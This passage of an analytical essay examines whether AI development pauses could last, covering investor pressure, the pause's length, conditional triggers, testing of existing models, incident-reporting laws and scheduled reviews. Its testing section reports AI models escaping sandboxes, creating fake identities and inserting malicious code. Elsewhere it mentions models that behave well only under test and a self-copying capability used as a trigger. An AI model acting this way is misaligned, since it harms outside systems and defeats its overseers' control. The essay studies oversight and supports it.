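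Financial pressure could also weaken support for a pause. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, and some shareholders wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, 刘 reports. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so it too now has public investors who will ask when the new model is coming. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last.

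Some of the companies' interests favour continuing a pause. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. Such a company could use the chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers. It might be content with a few months' delay as long as its competitors had to stop too. Pressure to end the pause would build later, when investors who had paid for future growth did not see it.

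Organised opposition did more than public doubt to end several of the protections described earlier. If an AI pause followed the same pattern, it could end while most voters still supported it.

### Six weeks, one year and ten years

Which of these pressures matters depends on how long the pause lasts. The table compares two observers who, as before, start out 50% confident that there is a danger with a 5% chance of striking each year. One ignores the pause when interpreting the calm, and the other believes the pause prevents nine in ten disasters.

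| | Six-week delay by one company | One-year national halt | Ten-year treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after calm, ignoring the pause | 49.9% | 49% | 37% |
| Belief after calm, trusting the pause | 50% | 49.9% | 49% |
| American lead over China used up | At most about a quarter | All or nearly all | None, if China complies |
| Who must keep agreeing | The company's leaders | The national government | Many governments, through several elections |

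A six-week delay is safe from the preparedness paradox because it ends before anyone could conclude from the calm that it was unnecessary, but it may achieve very little. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland and his colleagues, however, estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the next model benefits.

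In their model, another of Anthropic's measures matters more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and an AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as law, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model. The public would barely notice these waits, so they might last longer than an outright halt, but few people would notice or defend them if a government dropped them.

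The one-year national halt looks the most fragile, though calm would have little to do with it. A year would use up most or all of the American lead, and supporters would have to explain every new Chinese model. Lifland and his colleagues see such a pause mainly as an opening move in negotiations with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. The pause could therefore end even if nobody had stopped believing in the danger.

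Under a ten-year treaty, competition would matter less and memory would matter more. Many people voting by the end would have been children when it began. Computer chips and training methods would presumably have improved, so a small group could build what only the largest companies can build today. Governments would have to tighten the limits to keep the same protection, asking for more sacrifice when the danger seemed remote. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs cheaply, but the only substitute for more capable AI is the AI that already exists. The temptation to leave the treaty would probably grow each year.

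Lifland and his colleagues think the world needs many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. If they are right, a long pause would do the most good, but it is also the kind most vulnerable to the preparedness paradox.

### Triggers and restart conditions

People could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what would start a pause and what would end it. A conditional pause begins only when AI systems pass some test of dangerous ability and continues until developers can show that they have the risk under control. One trigger might be a model completing, without help, most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers.

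A pause triggered by a failed safety test leaves a record of why people were worried. Suppose the test result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Someone who starts at 50% should then be about 91% confident that the danger is real, and a quiet year afterwards barely changes this, even if that person doesn't consider that the pause may be why the year was quiet. Supporters of an unconditional pause have no dated test result to point to. Conditional pauses may also be easier to agree on, because many people who oppose stopping now would accept that nobody should build an AI system that has failed a safety test.

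OpenAI's August pause shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. The company had a written threshold, found that Astra might have reached it, and paused. But OpenAI alone set the threshold and judged the evidence, and it announced at the same time that it was rewriting the document that contained the threshold. Its restart condition in September was that it should be "confident", which no outsider can check.

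OpenAI has since proposed that all developers agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a company would pass. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that anyone can yet assess such safeguards well enough to rely on them. They would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors can measure.

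A trigger misses any danger that nobody thought to test for, and any model that behaves well only when it is being tested. It can also make a pause end too soon. Once developers meet the restart condition, they will expect to restart, and anyone who has since found a different danger will seem to be changing the terms unfairly. The seven-month moratorium on DNA experiments ended roughly this way, once the scientists had agreed on safety rules, though little harm followed. With AI, it would help to state beforehand that new evidence can add conditions, and what kind of evidence would count.

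### Testing the models that already exist

During a pause, researchers could keep testing models that companies had already built. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). With results like these, the public could judge the risk by more than the absence of disasters.

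Serious failures can be rare, so researchers would have to look hard to find them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs, in which its models had got out of a sandbox and reached real computer systems. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about an 80% chance of finding no such incidents. Researchers also can't rely on victims to report them, since two of the companies affected hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

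Tests of existing models cannot show what the next generation would have done, and that is what a pause is mainly supposed to prevent. Researchers could compare several generations to see whether dangerous behaviour increases with ability, but the next generation could be more or less dangerous than the trend suggests.

Good results could also hasten the end of the pause. If researchers spent two years fixing the faults they found, the old models would eventually pass every test, and companies would argue that they had solved the problem, but the fixes might fail on a more capable model. To maintain support for the pause, researchers could keep copies of the models without the fixes and go on testing them in isolation, much as engineers tested unrepaired machines before 2000. The public could then see that the faults were still there without the fixes.

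Testing has its own dangers, since the Hugging Face attack began during a test. In September OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its newest models. This was sensible after an escape, but a long pause that also stopped evaluations would remove the best source of evidence for continuing the pause.

### Incident reports

Two American state laws will produce official records of AI safety incidents whether or not there is a pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Regular reports about existing models would remind people that the danger had not gone away.

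But SB 53 sets a high bar for what developers must report. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model to get round its developer's safety controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so a developer could argue that a similar incident need not be reported. California will keep individual reports confidential and publish an anonymised summary once a year.

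These laws could therefore work against a pause. A year with many alarming escapes and no injuries might produce an official summary with few incidents or none, and opponents of the pause would cite it as proof that AI was safe. Regulators could avoid this by also collecting reports of near misses, as aviation authorities do, and by stating how many models and hours of use the figures cover. The reports would also be more useful if they separated incidents caused by AI systems acting on their own from those caused by criminals using AI.

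### Scheduled reviews

Independent experts could also review a pause on fixed dates, as scientists review the ozone layer every four years. They would report what tests had found, whether developers had met the restart conditions, and what a new model could probably do if companies trained it now, which nobody else would have a duty to estimate.

Reviewers need access to the companies. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as its employees, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. Evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped training, which would answer the complaint people made about all the large pauses of 2026. They could not inspect a model that nobody had built, so their forecasts of what it would do would depend on judgement. Reviewers who had spent years inside a company might also come to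 share its outlook.

Each review would also give opponents a date to organise around. A panel that met every year and reported "no new evidence of danger" would weaken support even if the pause was why there was none. Reviewers could lessen this effect by always reporting what they would expect to see if the pause were working, so that readers did not take a lack of evidence as a sign of safety.

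Much depends on what happens if the reviewers disagree. If the pause lapses unless governments renew it, its supporters have to win every time, with fewer frightening events to point to each time. If it continues unless governments vote to end it, it is much more likely to last as attention fades, but it may also continue after the danger has passed. A commenter on Grace's post feared this, arguing that a regulator whose only job is to prevent accidents never has a reason to let a technology go ahead. A compromise would be to continue the pause by default for a fixed number of years and then require a vote, with the restart conditions and test results published well beforehand. The first period would have to be long enough for researchers to learn something, which could mean several years for a problem as hard as aligning superintelligent AI.
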